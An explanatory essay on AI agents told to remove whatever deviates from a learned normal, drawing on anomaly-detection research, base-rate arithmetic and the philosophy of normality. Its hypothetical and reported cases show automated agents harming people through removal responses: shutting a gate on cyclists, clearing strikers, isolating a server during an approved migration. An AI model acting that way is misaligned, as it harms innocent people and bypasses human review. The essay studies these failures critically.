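# Objectives that tell an AI to remove whatever deviates from a learned normal

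## What the objective asks for, and how a machine learns what is normal

Anomaly detection is the part of statistics and machine learning that looks for cases that do not fit the general pattern of a dataset. Banks run it on card payments, factories on photographs of their products, and network operators on traffic. In most of these uses, the system raises an alarm and a person investigates. Operators instruct some AI systems to go further and eliminate whatever deviates from normal (a *removal objective*) or return the world to a normal or earlier state (a *restoration objective*). In these systems, "normal" is defined by a model estimated from examples of ordinary life (a *learned normal*) rather than by a written list.

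Suppose a university gives an AI agent the feed from a fixed camera above a campus walkway, several weeks of recorded video, control of a loudspeaker and a gate, and the authority to send a guard. The university tells the agent to keep the walkway normal but doesn't define normal, expecting the agent to learn that from the video. The video happens to show only people on foot. When a cyclist rides into view, the agent shuts the gate.

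Everything in this story except the response is routine research. In *A Survey of Single-Scene Video Anomaly Detection*, Ramachandra, Jones and Vatsavai (2020) name UCSD Ped1 and Ped2, two collections of clips from fixed cameras above pedestrian walkways, as the most widely used data in the field. The training clips contain only normal activity. In the test clips, any object other than a pedestrian counts as a deviation, and so does unusual movement by a pedestrian. The labels include "biker", "skater", "cart", "wheelchair" and "walk across". A typical program computes features from the normal video and fits a model to them. It then computes the same features from new video, scores how badly each part of each frame fits the model, and marks the parts whose score passes a cut-off.

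The agent at the gate has those two components, a learned normal and a *threshold*, plus a *response*, which is what it does to anything that crosses the threshold. The three usually come from different sources. The footage determines the learned normal, an engineer sets the threshold by deciding how many false alarms are tolerable, and the person who writes the instruction chooses the response, often with a single verb such as "remove".

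Without the threshold, the agent would have nothing to act on. Ramachandra and colleagues write, "Every activity is anomalous to some extent." A tall man in a red shirt walking at one metre per second may never have appeared in the training video, but people much like him did, so he should get a low score. A man three metres tall, or one moving at ten metres per second, should get a much higher one. Scores run continuously between the two, so somebody has to choose the score at which an activity is anomalous enough to act on.

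### Normal as a crowded region

Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, start from the everyday idea of an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality" and make both halves of it exact. The concept of normality becomes a probability distribution, P⁺, the true law of normal behaviour for the task at hand. Its density at a point x is p⁺(x). The deviations are then the set

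A = {x : p⁺(x) ≤ τ},

where τ (tau) is the threshold, low enough that normal behaviour seldom lands in A.

On the walkway, x might list one moving object's height, width, speed, direction and place in the frame. Density measures how closely normal cases are concentrated around x. For speed, multiplying the density by the width of a narrow band gives roughly the share of walkers in that band. The density itself is not a probability, since the chance that someone walks at exactly 1.4 metres per second is zero. The density p⁺ is low where there are almost no normal cases, and anything that appears there is a deviation, whatever its cause.

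This is useful only if normal cases cluster together. Ruff and colleagues call this the concentration assumption. It holds that for some density threshold, the region above the threshold is small and bounded, even if normal cases can in principle occur anywhere. Deviations need not be concentrated. For example, the standard Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, extends along the whole number line, yet about 95% of its probability lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. The density is about 0.40 at the mean and about 0.058 at 1.96 standard deviations on either side, so a threshold of τ = 0.058 excludes the same cases as a decision to cut off the rarest 5%.

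If walking speeds on the walkway follow a bell curve with a mean of 1.4 metres per second and a standard deviation of 0.25 (invented but plausible numbers), the normal region runs from 0.91 to 1.89 metres per second. Of a thousand people who walk past on an ordinary day, about fifty fall outside it, though all of them belong to P⁺. An engineer who sets the threshold as a share of cases therefore decides in advance what fraction of ordinary people the agent will treat as deviations. A large share can make sense where a miss would be serious, as in medical diagnosis or fraud detection, but Ruff and colleagues warn that it leads to high false alarm rates, which are a particular nuisance in monitoring tasks that generate a lot of data.

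A further difficulty is that nobody running such a system has P⁺. They have footage of whatever passed the camera. The standard theory assumes that the distribution of this footage is identical to P⁺, which Ruff and colleagues say is often invalid in practice. They write the more realistic case as a mixture, (1 − η)P⁺ + ηP⁻, in which a fraction η of the training data comes from P⁻, the distribution of the things the system ought to catch. If a bicycle thief worked the path every night while the university was recording, the learned normal includes theft at night. Although "law of normal behaviour" sounds like a norm, the estimate is a summary of a few weeks of footage.

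### Learning without examples of harm

The main reason to learn from normal examples is that the university would never have enough videos of assaults, thefts and accidents to train a program to recognise them. Ramachandra and colleagues consider it unrealistic to collect video of every possible anomalous event and expensive to collect even a few, whereas ordinary footage is cheap. Harmful events also differ from one another far more than ordinary ones do, and some of them nobody has thought of yet, so a collection of known cases rarely represents the rest. Newer methods still face this problem. *Learning a Normal World Model for Few-Shot Boundary-Calibrated Abnormality Detection* (2026) cites the rarity of real abnormal samples as the reason for using so few. The usual solution is *one-class learning*, in which the program learns what is normal from normal examples, with few or no examples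 of what it should catch.

An ordinary classifier is trained to limit both false alarms on normal cases and missed harmful ones. Normal footage can be used to estimate the rate of false alarms, but not the rate of misses. A program that minimised only false alarms could accept everything as normal, so designers need a substitute for the miss rate. They commonly use the size of the normal region, which they make as small as possible. Ruff and colleagues trace this choice to the assumption that harmful cases are spread evenly over all possible observations, in which case a smaller region lets fewer of them through.

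That even spread is a default for people who know nothing about the harmful cases, and the review presents it that way. It may be a fair default for scratches on a metal part. On a walkway, it treats a man in a chicken costume the same as a man with a knife if neither appears in the training video. The method has to assume something about danger, and it uses this assumption because it needs no data, not because anyone has found that rare things are dangerous.

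Ruff and colleagues sort the methods into three main families:

- Density models estimate p⁺ directly. The simplest fits a multivariate Gaussian to the training data and measures how far a new case lies from the mean, allowing for spread and correlation. More flexible estimators follow irregular shapes, but the number of examples they need grows exponentially with the number of features.
- One-class boundaries skip the density and look only for the edge of the normal region. Support vector data description finds a small sphere around the training examples by minimising R² + (1/νn) Σ ξᵢ, where R is the radius, n the number of examples and ξᵢ the penalty for leaving example i outside. The setting ν is roughly the share of training examples that the designer is willing to leave out to keep the sphere tight.
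- Reconstruction models compress each example into a short code and rebuild it from the code. Training makes the rebuilding accurate for normal cases, and the squared error on a new case is its score. A network that has only ever compressed pedestrians would probably rebuild a cyclist badly, and the mismatch is what raises the alarm.

Whichever family a designer picks, a case can deviate in different ways. A *point deviation* is one case that is unusual by itself, such as the cyclist among pedestrians. A *contextual deviation* is unusual only given a time, place or other circumstance t, so the relevant density is p⁺(x | t). *Context-aware Video Anomaly Detection in Long-Term Datasets* (2024) demonstrates this on the UCSD footage by moving three test clips with cyclists into the training data under the heading "Biker Day". The cyclists then count as normal only when that context is switched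 on. A *group deviation* is a set of cases that are unremarkable individually but odd together. Ramachandra and colleagues give the example of a marching band.

These distinctions matter more for removal than for detection, because in the last two kinds the fault is not in any single object. The cyclist on the wrong day deviates from a calendar, and the university could resolve that by changing the calendar. Each member of the band is only walking, which would be normal for one person alone. *A Typology of Data Anomalies* (Foorthuis, 2021) gives a similar example, a record that describes a dog as male, a puppy and pregnant. None of these values is strange alone, and nothing in the record shows which one to correct.

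### A dog, a rare cat and a new cat

Specialists sometimes use three words for what the threshold catches, which Ruff and colleagues illustrate with cats. If P⁺ is the distribution of cats, a dog is an *anomaly* in the strict sense, because it comes from a different distribution. A LaPerm, a rare breed, is an *outlier*, an improbable member of the normal population. A new breed is a *novelty*, a new region of a changing normal population. All three lie where density is low. Because the methods for detecting them are essentially the same, Ruff and colleagues drop the distinction and use "anomaly" for everything in A.

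That is sensible in a review of detection methods, but it becomes a problem when the objective is to remove what is detected, because the three call for different treatment. On the walkway, a delivery van that has taken a wrong turn is like the dog among cats, and a guard can reasonably direct it out. A very old man who takes ten minutes to cover the path is like the rare cat. He is still a pedestrian and should be left alone. Electric scooters that appear after the university opens a hire station are like the new breed, and the model should change to account for them (specialists call such change over time concept drift). The agent may well give all three the same score. To tell them apart, it would have to know what process produced each one, and a probability density doesn't contain that information. Even in its strict sense, "anomaly" means only that something has a different origin,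 not that it has done anything wrong.

"Outlier removal" is an accepted term in statistics. *On the Nature and Types of Anomalies* (Foorthuis, 2020) traces the study of outliers back to Bernoulli in 1777 and describes a tradition mainly concerned with rejecting or accommodating extreme cases that hamper statistical inference. Anomalies began to play a crucial role in detecting intruders in computer systems only at the end of the 1980s. An analyst who removes an outlier deletes a row from a table, which does not harm the person the row describes, but an agent that controls a gate has no table to edit and would have to act on the person directly.

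### Learned and specified normal

A normal can also be written down. Ruff and colleagues mention that a user sometimes specifies the concept of normality, "as in juridical laws". A *specified normal* of this kind may be a statute, a blueprint or a configuration file. For the walkway, it could be a by-law against cycling between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. A cyclist at noon breaks the by-law and also deviates from the learned normal. At 7 p.m. the by-law permits cycling, but the cyclist still deviates from the learned normal if nobody happened to cycle in the evening during the weeks of recording. A woman who stands still for an hour holding a placard also deviates from the learned normal, though no by-law mentions her.

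A specified normal has an author, and people can read, dispute and repeal it. It is also easier to check than a learned one. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (2026), a computer security paper, argues for deterministic rules over probabilistic decisions because the rules are easier to inspect, reproduce and test at boundary values.

A written specification and a learned normal differ most when somebody changes what counts as acceptable. *Novel Anomaly Detection Scenarios and Evaluation Metrics* (Saito, Kamiya and Hotta, 2026) describes a factory that decides to accept small defects it used to reject. The factory could update a written specification by editing one line, but a learned normal needs new training. The experimenters took pictures of defects such as broken metal grids, put half of them into the training set as normal,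 and tested the detector on the other half. They report that conventional models tend to keep giving high scores to the newly permitted features, and so keep flagging them after the change. The images don't show whether a defect is permitted, because that depends on a decision by somebody with the authority to make it.

Written standards also have a weakness, because nobody can list everything. *Cerberus* (2025), a video system that checks scenes against short descriptions of normal behaviour, gives the example of pedestrians keeping to the pavement while someone lies unconscious on the road. The scene matches a rule for normal behaviour even though something is badly wrong. Designers have therefore begun to combine the two approaches. *ESOM* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned model to interpret video but lets the user state in ordinary words what counts as abnormal, because that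 varies by period, policy and scene; smoking is one of its examples.

Other systems that mix specification with learning only appear to be specified. *HyCoVAD* (Hemmatyar, Jafari Siavoshani and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write the rules from descriptions of sampled frames. The prompt requires that "there should not be anything odd or out of ordinary" on the street or the campus sidewalk, and a second prompt has the model apply the stricter rule when draft rules conflict. In the paper's worked example, a person is described as "possibly walking or riding a scooter" on a sidewalk next to a crosswalk. The system classifies this as an anomaly that breaks three rules, including "Individuals must move in a predictable and safe manner", and its verdict treats the person as definitely riding a scooter, and as being on the crosswalk. The language model was Llama 3.3, which is well behind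 today's best. A current model might read the scene correctly, but it would still be enforcing a rule that no university made.

### From an alert to an act

Computer security, the field with the longest experience of connecting a detector to a response, distinguishes detection systems from prevention systems. According to guidance from the US standards institute NIST, reposted by Information Security News, a detection system identifies and reports possible intrusions, while a prevention system does the same and may also try to stop them. Some commercial products come close to a pure removal objective. Darktrace's *Autonomous Response* includes an action named "Enforce pattern of life", which allows a device to do only what the system considers normal for that device or its peer group. The company says many customers start by confirming each action themselves and switch to fully autonomous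 operation within weeks.

The detector may be exactly as accurate after the switch as before. What changes is the route from a mistake to a loss, and Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, separate the two with a simple product:

expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H].

F is a failure of the system, H is harm, S is the severity of the harm and A is the level of automation. P(F) is a property of the model. Under their assumptions, the middle term is the probability that a person or system carries out the mistaken output, and it rises with automation. In an illustration based on a trading firm's collapse, they assume rather than measure this probability, setting it at 0.15 under close human oversight and 0.9 with almost none. If the probability of failure and the severity stay the same, the expected loss is six times as large with almost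 no oversight as with close oversight.

The formula counts no loss when the system does nothing, even if an intruder roams the network while an analyst is at lunch. Speed is the main argument for automatic response, and it is a serious one, but the response itself can do damage. According to *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), false positives in power grids and water treatment can disrupt operations about as much as the attacks that the defence is meant to prevent. *SecODD* (2026) describes a scenario in which a defence agent detects bulk file renaming on a critical server, classifies it as ransomware and isolates the server. The renaming was an approved migration, and the isolation disrupts a service that customers were using.

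A person who reviews alerts catches many of these errors before they disrupt anyone's work. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) found that, in a simulated corporate network, detectors that alert on single signals caught many of the attacks only by also raising hundreds or thousands of false alarms a day, which is too many for analysts to handle. If each alarm triggered a response, the false alarms would also interrupt backups, software launches and other legitimate work hundreds or thousands of times a day.

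The analyst also separates anomalies that don't belong from normal cases that are rare or new. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026) advises organisations to automate the response to well-understood categories of threat in which they have high confidence, and to require approval for unclassified anomalies and for anything that restricts access. But unclassified cases are the reason for having a learned normal, since a written rule could handle the familiar ones. An unqualified instruction to remove whatever deviates therefore automates the decisions that this advice reserves for a person.

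An agent that acts also changes what it sees next. After a month of closed gates, the cyclists take another road, and new footage of the walkway shows even fewer bicycles.

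## Unusual, harmful and wrong are three different things

The university in the example presumably had nothing against cyclists. It wanted fewer thefts, assaults and accidents, and hoped that an agent that removed whatever was out of the ordinary would remove those too. Written out as an argument, the hope needs three premises:

1. The model captures what is usual on the walkway.
2. What is unusual is probably harmful.
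3. Removing what is unusual makes things better.

Suppose for now that premise 1 is true, because the university recorded for long enough and no thief passed the camera. Premises 2 and 3 are still unsettled, because they concern harm and its remedies, and weeks of footage in which nothing bad happens provide no evidence about either.

Few people would accept premise 2 as worded, since anyone can think of unusual things that do no harm. More people would accept it if "abnormal" replaced "unusual", because "abnormal" already suggests that something is wrong.

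### What "normal" means

Something can be normal in the sense that it is common, that it works as things of its kind are meant to, or that it is as it ought to be. It can easily be normal in one sense and not in another. On a road where nearly everyone speeds, the one car that keeps to the limit is statistically abnormal, so a detector trained on that road would flag it. But the car is in perfect working order, and its driver is the only one obeying the law.

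The philosopher Ian Hacking thought that the word "normal" encourages people to confuse these senses. In *The Taming of Chance*, he described it as "whispering in your ear that what is normal is also all right". Boorse (2022) retells the history behind this remark in *The Meaning of Clinical Normality* to dispute part of it. The Latin *norma* was a carpenter's square. In 1828 the French physician Broussais used "normal" for the healthy state of an organ, and explained disease as an excess of normal excitation. Auguste Comte then applied the word to whole societies, where it came to mean a purified state to strive for.

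The astronomer Adolphe Quetelet took the bell curve that astronomers used for errors of measurement and applied it to human beings. On one reading, which Boorse takes from the philosopher Elliott Sober, Quetelet regarded the differences between people as errors too, nature's failed attempts to produce the average man. Francis Galton later used the same curve without treating the spread as error. He considered the middle mediocre and some of the extremes superb. An objective that tells an AI to remove whatever deviates from a learned normal treats variation as error, as Quetelet did on that reading. According to Boorse, medicine has no place for the thesis that all human variation is pathological.

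The French philosopher and physician Georges Canguilhem argued against treating the average as healthy. In a line quoted in New Humanist's *What is the meaning of good health*, he says that to call a man normal is "not a judgment of reality but rather a judgment of value". His example is short sight, which would be normal in a farming or herding society but abnormal for sailing or flying, because the demands on the eyes differ. In a passage that opens NYU Press' *Normal*, he traces the word to the carpenter's square. A norm is something people use "to right, to square, to straighten", and so to impose a requirement on what exists. By that definition, a learned normal becomes a norm only when somebody attaches a response to it.

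Boorse rejects the idea that "normal" ever contains a value judgment. He argues that in ordinary use it means "typical", "at least typical" or "at most typical", and that listeners supply the rest from what they already value. A politician who promises a return to normal crime levels during a crime wave is not promising to prevent record lows. This seems right about the politician, but the dispute matters little for a machine, because the value is missing from the frequencies whether it belongs to the word or to the listener. An agent given the politician's promise as a restoration objective, with a threshold on both sides of the average, would have to treat a year with unusually little crime as a problem.

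### Working as designed

Boorse also made the most serious attempt to define "in good order" statistically, in *Health as a Theoretical Concept* (1977). He starts with a reference class, a group of organisms with a uniform functional design, such as one age group of one sex of a species. The normal function of a part is its statistically typical contribution to the individual's survival and reproduction. Health is the ability of every internal part to perform all its normal functions on the usual occasions, at least as well as is typical for the class. A disease is an internal state that lowers one or more of these abilities below typical efficiency.

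So Boorse does use statistics, but he applies them to how well a part of the body does its job, and he counts only shortfalls as disease. Red hair is unusual but healthy. A long-distance runner's heart is unusual because it pumps so well. Tooth decay, hardening of the arteries and minor lung irritation are close to universal, but medicine still classes them as diseases. A detector trained on the general population would classify all three conditions as normal.

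Common diseases are also a problem for Boorse, because a fault that everyone has cannot be below what is typical. The paper proposes an extra clause that also counts as disease any limit on function caused by the environment, such as lung damage from polluted air. This is a sensible fix, but it relies on causes, which a table of frequencies does not contain.

Dysfunction is not the same as harm. Boorse notes that cowpox could save a person's life in a smallpox epidemic, and that short sight benefits someone who wants to avoid serving in the infantry. His account still classes both as diseases. Wakefield (2014), in *The Biostatistical Theory Versus the Harmful Dysfunction Analysis, Part 1*, questions whether the failure of a part is enough to make a disorder, and favours a definition that also requires harm. Boorse (2024), in *Wakefield's Harm-Based Critique of the Biostatistical Theory*,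 defends leaving harm out. They disagree about what "disorder" should mean, but both need to distinguish the failure of a part from harm to the person. Premise 2 treats what is unusual as faulty, and what is faulty as harmful.

### What people have in mind when they ask for normal

A person who tells an agent to keep things normal probably doesn't mean the average. Bear and Knobe, in *Normality* (2017), tested this by asking 92 people online about 20 everyday quantities. They assigned each person at random to one of three groups, so that about thirty people estimated the average amount, another thirty gave the ideal amount, and the rest said what a normal amount was. Some of the mean answers were:

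| Quantity | Average | Ideal | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television a day | 4.00 | 2.34 | 3.03 |
| Lies told a week | 24.25 | 2.75 | 8.43 |
| Servings of vegetables a month | 34.81 | 67.67 | 51.97 |
| Students who cheat on an exam (%) | 34.64 | 3.50 | 15.97 |
| Romantic partners in a lifetime | 8.04 | 4.25 | 8.47 |

The normal amount fell between the average and the ideal for 70% of the quantities, compared with about a third expected by chance. Romantic partners were one of the exceptions. In a regression on the logarithms of the answers, both the average and the ideal mattered, with weights of 0.70 and 0.33.

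The 70% calls for caution because Bear and Knobe chose quantities for which they expected the average and the ideal to differ. The wording may also have contributed to the result. The question about the average asked about hours "that a person watches", while the other two asked about hours "for a person to watch", which sounds more like a request for advice.

Their last study avoids most of this by inventing a hunting tool, the "stagnar". In its first part, 302 people saw pictures of 100 stagnars for one second each, with a grade from A to F for how well each one hunted. The experimenters separately varied the tool's average length and its ideal length, the one that earned an A. Participants then adjusted a slider to show either a normal stagnar or an average one. Both the average and the ideal length affected the normal settings. The ideal length did not shift the average settings towards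 it, so participants had not simply misremembered what they saw. The relationship was loose, though, as only 47% of the normal settings lay between the average and the ideal, and the two together explained 15% of the variation.

An agent with a learned normal would therefore aim at a different target from the person instructing it. If the guesses about exams are roughly right, an agent that held cheating at its usual rate would leave a third of the students cheating. The people in the study would call half that rate normal, and would prefer almost no cheating.

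There is limited evidence that a language model interprets the request better, as one might expect of a system that learned from human writing. *Exploring Value Biases* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024) put similar questions to GPT-4, which newer models have long since overtaken, asking for the average, the ideal and the first number that came to mind. For 24 of 36 topics, the first number was on the ideal side of the average. However, 28 of the 36 first numbers lie between 2 and 5 whatever the question was, including 3.7 calories a day, so any topic with a high average and a low ideal would have counted as a success.

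Their experiment with an invented hobby, "glubbing", is more convincing. The prompt listed the hours 100 people spent on it each week, with a grade for each. GPT-4 reported the average accurately, but its first number leaned towards the hours with better grades.

The training that turns a language model into an assistant may add a bias of its own. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 pairs of models, one from before and one from after this training, which makes answers more acceptable to people. The models had to predict more than 10,000 real decisions in games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated cooperation. The model from before the training predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. In games that people played only once, the model from after the training predicted better, by about four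 to one.

Shapira and colleagues attribute the difference to history. Over many rounds, people retaliate, return favours and adapt to each other, and a model that predicts approved behaviour does not capture this. They did not test anomaly detection, but a monitor built on such an assistant could plausibly flag hard bargaining as abnormal in a market where everybody bargains hard. In that case premise 1 fails as well, because the model describes what people approve of rather than what is usual.

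### How often the unusual is harmful

Premise 2 is a claim about a proportion, the share of flagged events that are harmful. If H stands for a harmful event and D for one that the detector flags as a deviation, Bayes' theorem gives

P(H | D) = P(H) P(D | H) / [P(H) P(D | H) + P(not H) P(D | not H)].

P(H) is the *base rate*, the share of all events that are harmful. Suppose 100 of a million events on the walkway are harmful, and a detector catches 99% of the harmful events and flags 1% of the rest. It flags 99 harmful events and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. If the agent removes everything flagged, only 99 of its 10,098 removals, about 1%, are justified.

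If about one event in 10,000 is harmful, a detector that is 99% accurate on both harmful and harmless events is wrong about roughly 99% of the things it flags. For at least half of the removals to be justified, it could flag no more than about one harmless event in 10,000.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) shows that when intrusions are rare, even a detector that catches all of them can produce mostly false alarms. Axelsson imagined a small office network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 harmless records. At one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real. The published anomaly detection results that Axelsson found had false alarm rates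 at least ten times too high.

Those detectors are now very old, and better ones exist. But a better detector doesn't change the base rate, and Axelsson expected faster computers to lower it further by producing more harmless records for every intrusion. The calculation may not fit one case Axelsson mentions, in which someone uses a stolen account for weeks. That leaves traces in far more than ten records, which gives a detector a better chance.

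A false alarm rate of 1% is also optimistic for an agent that watches many things at once. Clinical laboratories have traditionally set the "normal range" of a blood test to cover the middle 95% of apparently healthy people, so 5% of them fall outside it by definition. Boorse calculates that a person who takes 20 independent tests like this has a 64% chance of at least one result outside the range. The physician Edmond Murphy concluded that "a normal person is anyone who has not been sufficiently investigated", and meant this as a reason to reject the ranges. The same problem arises when an agent scores a pedestrian's speed, height, gait, clothing, route and companions.

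An alarm raises the chance that an event is harmful from one in 10,000 to nearly one in 100, making it about 98 times as high. This is the best defence of premise 2. It is a good reason to investigate, and detection systems have always relied on it, but premise 2 requires harm to be probable, and a chance of nearly 1% is too low for that.

A defender could drop that word and argue from the stakes, since preventing one murder may be worth a hundred closed gates. That may well be true, but someone has to say how bad each outcome is, and a model of what is usual has no information on that. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* takes a middle course, in which the operator waits according to a fixed policy before responding, rather than acting on every alarm or ignoring them all.

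The calculation so far assumes that harmful events look unusual, but common harms don't. In a polluted city, for example, lung irritation is normal and clear lungs are unusual. If the detector flags harmful events at the same 1% rate as harmless ones, the share of removals that are justified falls from one in 100 to one in 10,000, which is no better than picking events at random.

### Where a deviation is nearly always a fault

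In some places premise 2 is simply true. Consider a factory that makes 100,000 ball bearings from one drawing, of which 1,000 have a flaw. All the sound ones are nearly identical, so the detector can catch 99% of the flawed ones while flagging only one sound bearing in 10,000. It flags 990 bad bearings and about ten good ones, and 99% of the removals are justified. (The figures are invented, but the low false alarm rate is what one would hope for when the good examples barely vary.)

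The strongest reason to distrust the unusual is that most random changes to something that already works make it worse. Boorse makes a similar point about species, whose designs stay constant over long periods because natural selection removes most departures from them. A typical heart is a good guide to a healthy one because hearts became typical by working. In a factory, designers and inspectors do the selecting. But pedestrians are common on the campus walkway because it leads to the lecture halls, not because anyone selected them, so a cyclist's being unusual there is no evidence that something is wrong with the cyclist.

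Premise 2 holds, then, for a narrow system with a known function and little legitimate variety. If the system is narrow, a few measurements can cover most of what affects whether it works. If people know its function, they can say which departures impair it. If there is little legitimate variety, few harmless cases lie far from the centre, so false alarms are rare.

Boorse's definition of health contains much the same condition, because it compares an individual only with a class of uniform design. Where the design varies, as with eye colour, height or build, Boorse holds that no one version can be a requirement of health. Variety can make a detector fail even in medicine. Ruff and colleagues warn that, in biological data, healthy people often differ from each other as much as they differ from patients, or more.

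They also mention the patient who survives for many years with a disease that kills most people quickly. This patient appears in the same hospital records as the faults and scores just as high, but the deviation is welcome. The bearing factory has a version of this problem too. A bearing with unusually low friction is as far from the average as one with unusually high friction, and the detector will flag both unless somebody specifies which direction is worse.

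### Whether removing it helps

Even when a detector correctly finds a sign of real harm, removing that sign may do nothing useful, because the thing that deviates is often only an indicator. Boorse gives the example of protoporphyrin, a substance the body combines with iron to make the pigment of red blood cells. When iron runs short, protoporphyrin builds up. The high level is a reliable sign of trouble, but it is neither the dysfunction nor its cause. An agent that cleared protoporphyrin from the blood would leave the patient as short of iron as before and remove the evidence of the shortage. Suppressing inflammation might even make things worse, since inflammation can be the body's useful response to an injury.

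The defender's best examples are infections and malicious software, which are cured by removing something foreign. They fit an old theory of disease that Canguilhem (2000) describes in *A Vital Rationalist*, in which a sick body differs from a healthy one by the presence or absence of some definite thing. Even on this theory, removal is the cure only when something is present that shouldn't be. A patient with scurvy lacks vitamin C and needs to be given it. A rival theory, supported by hormonal disorders, explained disease as a disturbance of the whole organism. Treating these disorders means adjusting a balance, and there may be nothing to remove. An agent could learn to tell these cases apart, but it would need a model of causes, which an instruction to remove deviations doesn't require.

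Removal also destroys information. Studying the long-term survivor may lead to a treatment, and the physicist and historian Thomas Kuhn argued that persistent anomalies drive scientific revolutions. A laboratory that deleted every reading outside the expected range would learn little from its data.

Finally, a deviation can be harmful without being wrong. A strike is unusual and costs the employer money, as the strikers intend. In many countries, they have a legal right to strike. An agent that cleared the picket line from the university gate would be correct that the gathering was abnormal and harmful, but it would still violate the strikers' rights.

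## Why data alone do not settle what counts as a deviation

So far we have accepted premise 1, that the model captures what is usual on the walkway, without testing it. To test it, suppose the university has unlimited footage with no thieves in it and a program that recovers the distribution of walking speeds exactly. The university then asks the agent to treat the most unusual 5% of walkers as deviations.

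If walking speeds follow the bell curve used earlier, centred on 1.4 metres per second, several different rules would each flag 5% of walkers. The agent could flag everyone slower than 0.91 or faster than 1.89, only those slower than 0.99, or only those faster than 1.81. It could even flag those between 1.384 and 1.416, who walk at almost exactly the average speed. Le Lan and Dinh (2021) point out in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that infinitely many regions hold 95% of a distribution, so which 5% counts as unusual is a choice.

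Flagging the average walkers seems absurd, but the usual argument against it, which is based on density, depends on the engineer's choice to measure speed in metres per second. A density threshold picks out the smallest region that holds 95% of cases, and a region that leaves out the most crowded part is larger than it needs to be. Which region is smallest can change when speed is measured on a different scale.

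### The same walkers on another scale

Runners often record their pace, the time they take to cover a distance, instead of their speed. Pace in seconds per metre is 1 divided by speed, so it contains the same information. When walkers are measured by pace, though, the smallest region that holds 95% of them is about 0.50 to 1.03 seconds per metre, which corresponds to speeds of 0.97 to 2.01 metres per second.

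Two agents can each have a perfect model of the same thousand walkers and still flag different people as deviations. An agent that uses speed flags 25 slow walkers and 25 fast ones, while an agent that uses pace, the time taken per unit of distance, flags about 42 slow walkers and 8 fast ones. A man walking at 0.95 metres per second is flagged only by the agent that uses pace, and a woman walking at 1.95 only by the one that uses speed.

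Le Lan and Dinh distinguish the thing a detector judges, such as a walker, from the record of it. In classification, the label belongs to the thing. An encrypted photograph of a cat is still a photograph of a cat, and a perfect classifier could in principle recover the right label from the encrypted file. Le Lan and Dinh propose that anomaly detection should meet the same standard. Given unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the verdict should stay the same under any continuous, reversible change to the record.

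Density doesn't meet this standard. If z = f(x) is the new record, its density is

p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|,

where f′(x) is the amount by which f stretches the scale around x. (With several features, the determinant of the matrix of partial derivatives replaces f′.) Density falls where the new scale spreads cases out and rises where it packs them together. Pace spreads slow walkers out, which is why more of them end up below the threshold.

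If low density marks a deviation, changing the scale can reverse which values count as deviations. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 with density 2x, so values near 0 are the rarest. Squaring x stretches the scale by a factor of 2x, which makes the density uniform. Raising x to the fourth power stretches the scale by a factor of 4x³, which gives a density of 1/(2x²), highest near 0.

| Record | Density of the record at x | Least dense 5% of cases |
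|---|---|---|
| x | 2x | x below 0.22 |
| x² | 1 | none, since all values tie |
| x⁴ | 1/(2x²) | x above 0.97 |

The tie in the middle row would arise with almost any distribution, because replacing each value with the share of cases below it makes the distribution flat. A density model then gives every walker the same score. Le Lan and Dinh describe a similar construction for several features.

Le Lan and Dinh then prove a stronger result. For almost any ranking of cases, a reversible change in how the cases are recorded can make the densities match that ranking, and the change has to stretch only one feature. Someone who controls how cases are recorded could therefore make a density detector flag whichever group they liked without changing the model. Requiring the features to follow a standard distribution, such as a bell curve in two or more dimensions, does not solve the problem. Le Lan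 and Dinh show that a reversible change can still swap the densities of a normal case and a deviant one while leaving the overall distribution the same.

Features come from equipment built for other purposes, so they can affect what a detector rates as improbable even if nobody intended it. Le Lan and Dinh accept that people rarely design features to fool a detector, and an engineer might add that nobody records walkers by the fourth power of a measurement. But manufacturers tuned film and image sensors to the "Shirley card", a reference portrait that photo laboratories used to check skin tones, without thinking about which pixels a detector would later rate as improbable.

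Ordinary pixel values can mislead a detector too. In one of their examples, nearly all the pixels are close to black, spread evenly over a thousand shades. About one pixel in a thousand is white, and one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. People group the blacks together and see white specks on black. But the density model treats each shade separately, and white is about as common as any single shade of black, so a density threshold can single out only the grey pixels, which people would hardly notice. (The paper prints the share of white pixels as 1001⁻³, but its comparison of densities requires 1/1001.)

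One can also reject the standard itself, on the grounds that choosing a sensible scale is part of an engineer's job. That seems right, but the scale is then part of the definition of a deviation, and it did not come from the footage.

### Foreign images that score as more normal than normal ones

Engineers encountered a version of this problem before Le Lan and Dinh explained it. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained the density model Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then tested it on photographs of house numbers from another collection, SVHN. Glow assigned higher density to the house numbers than to the animals and vehicles, although it should have assigned them lower density.

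They measured this in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher density. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 and house numbers 2.39. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image, or a density ratio of roughly 2 to the power 3,300. Two other types of model made the same mistake, as did Glow when they trained it on pictures of clothing and tested it on handwritten digits. A model trained on house numbers did not assign higher density to the CIFAR-10 photographs.

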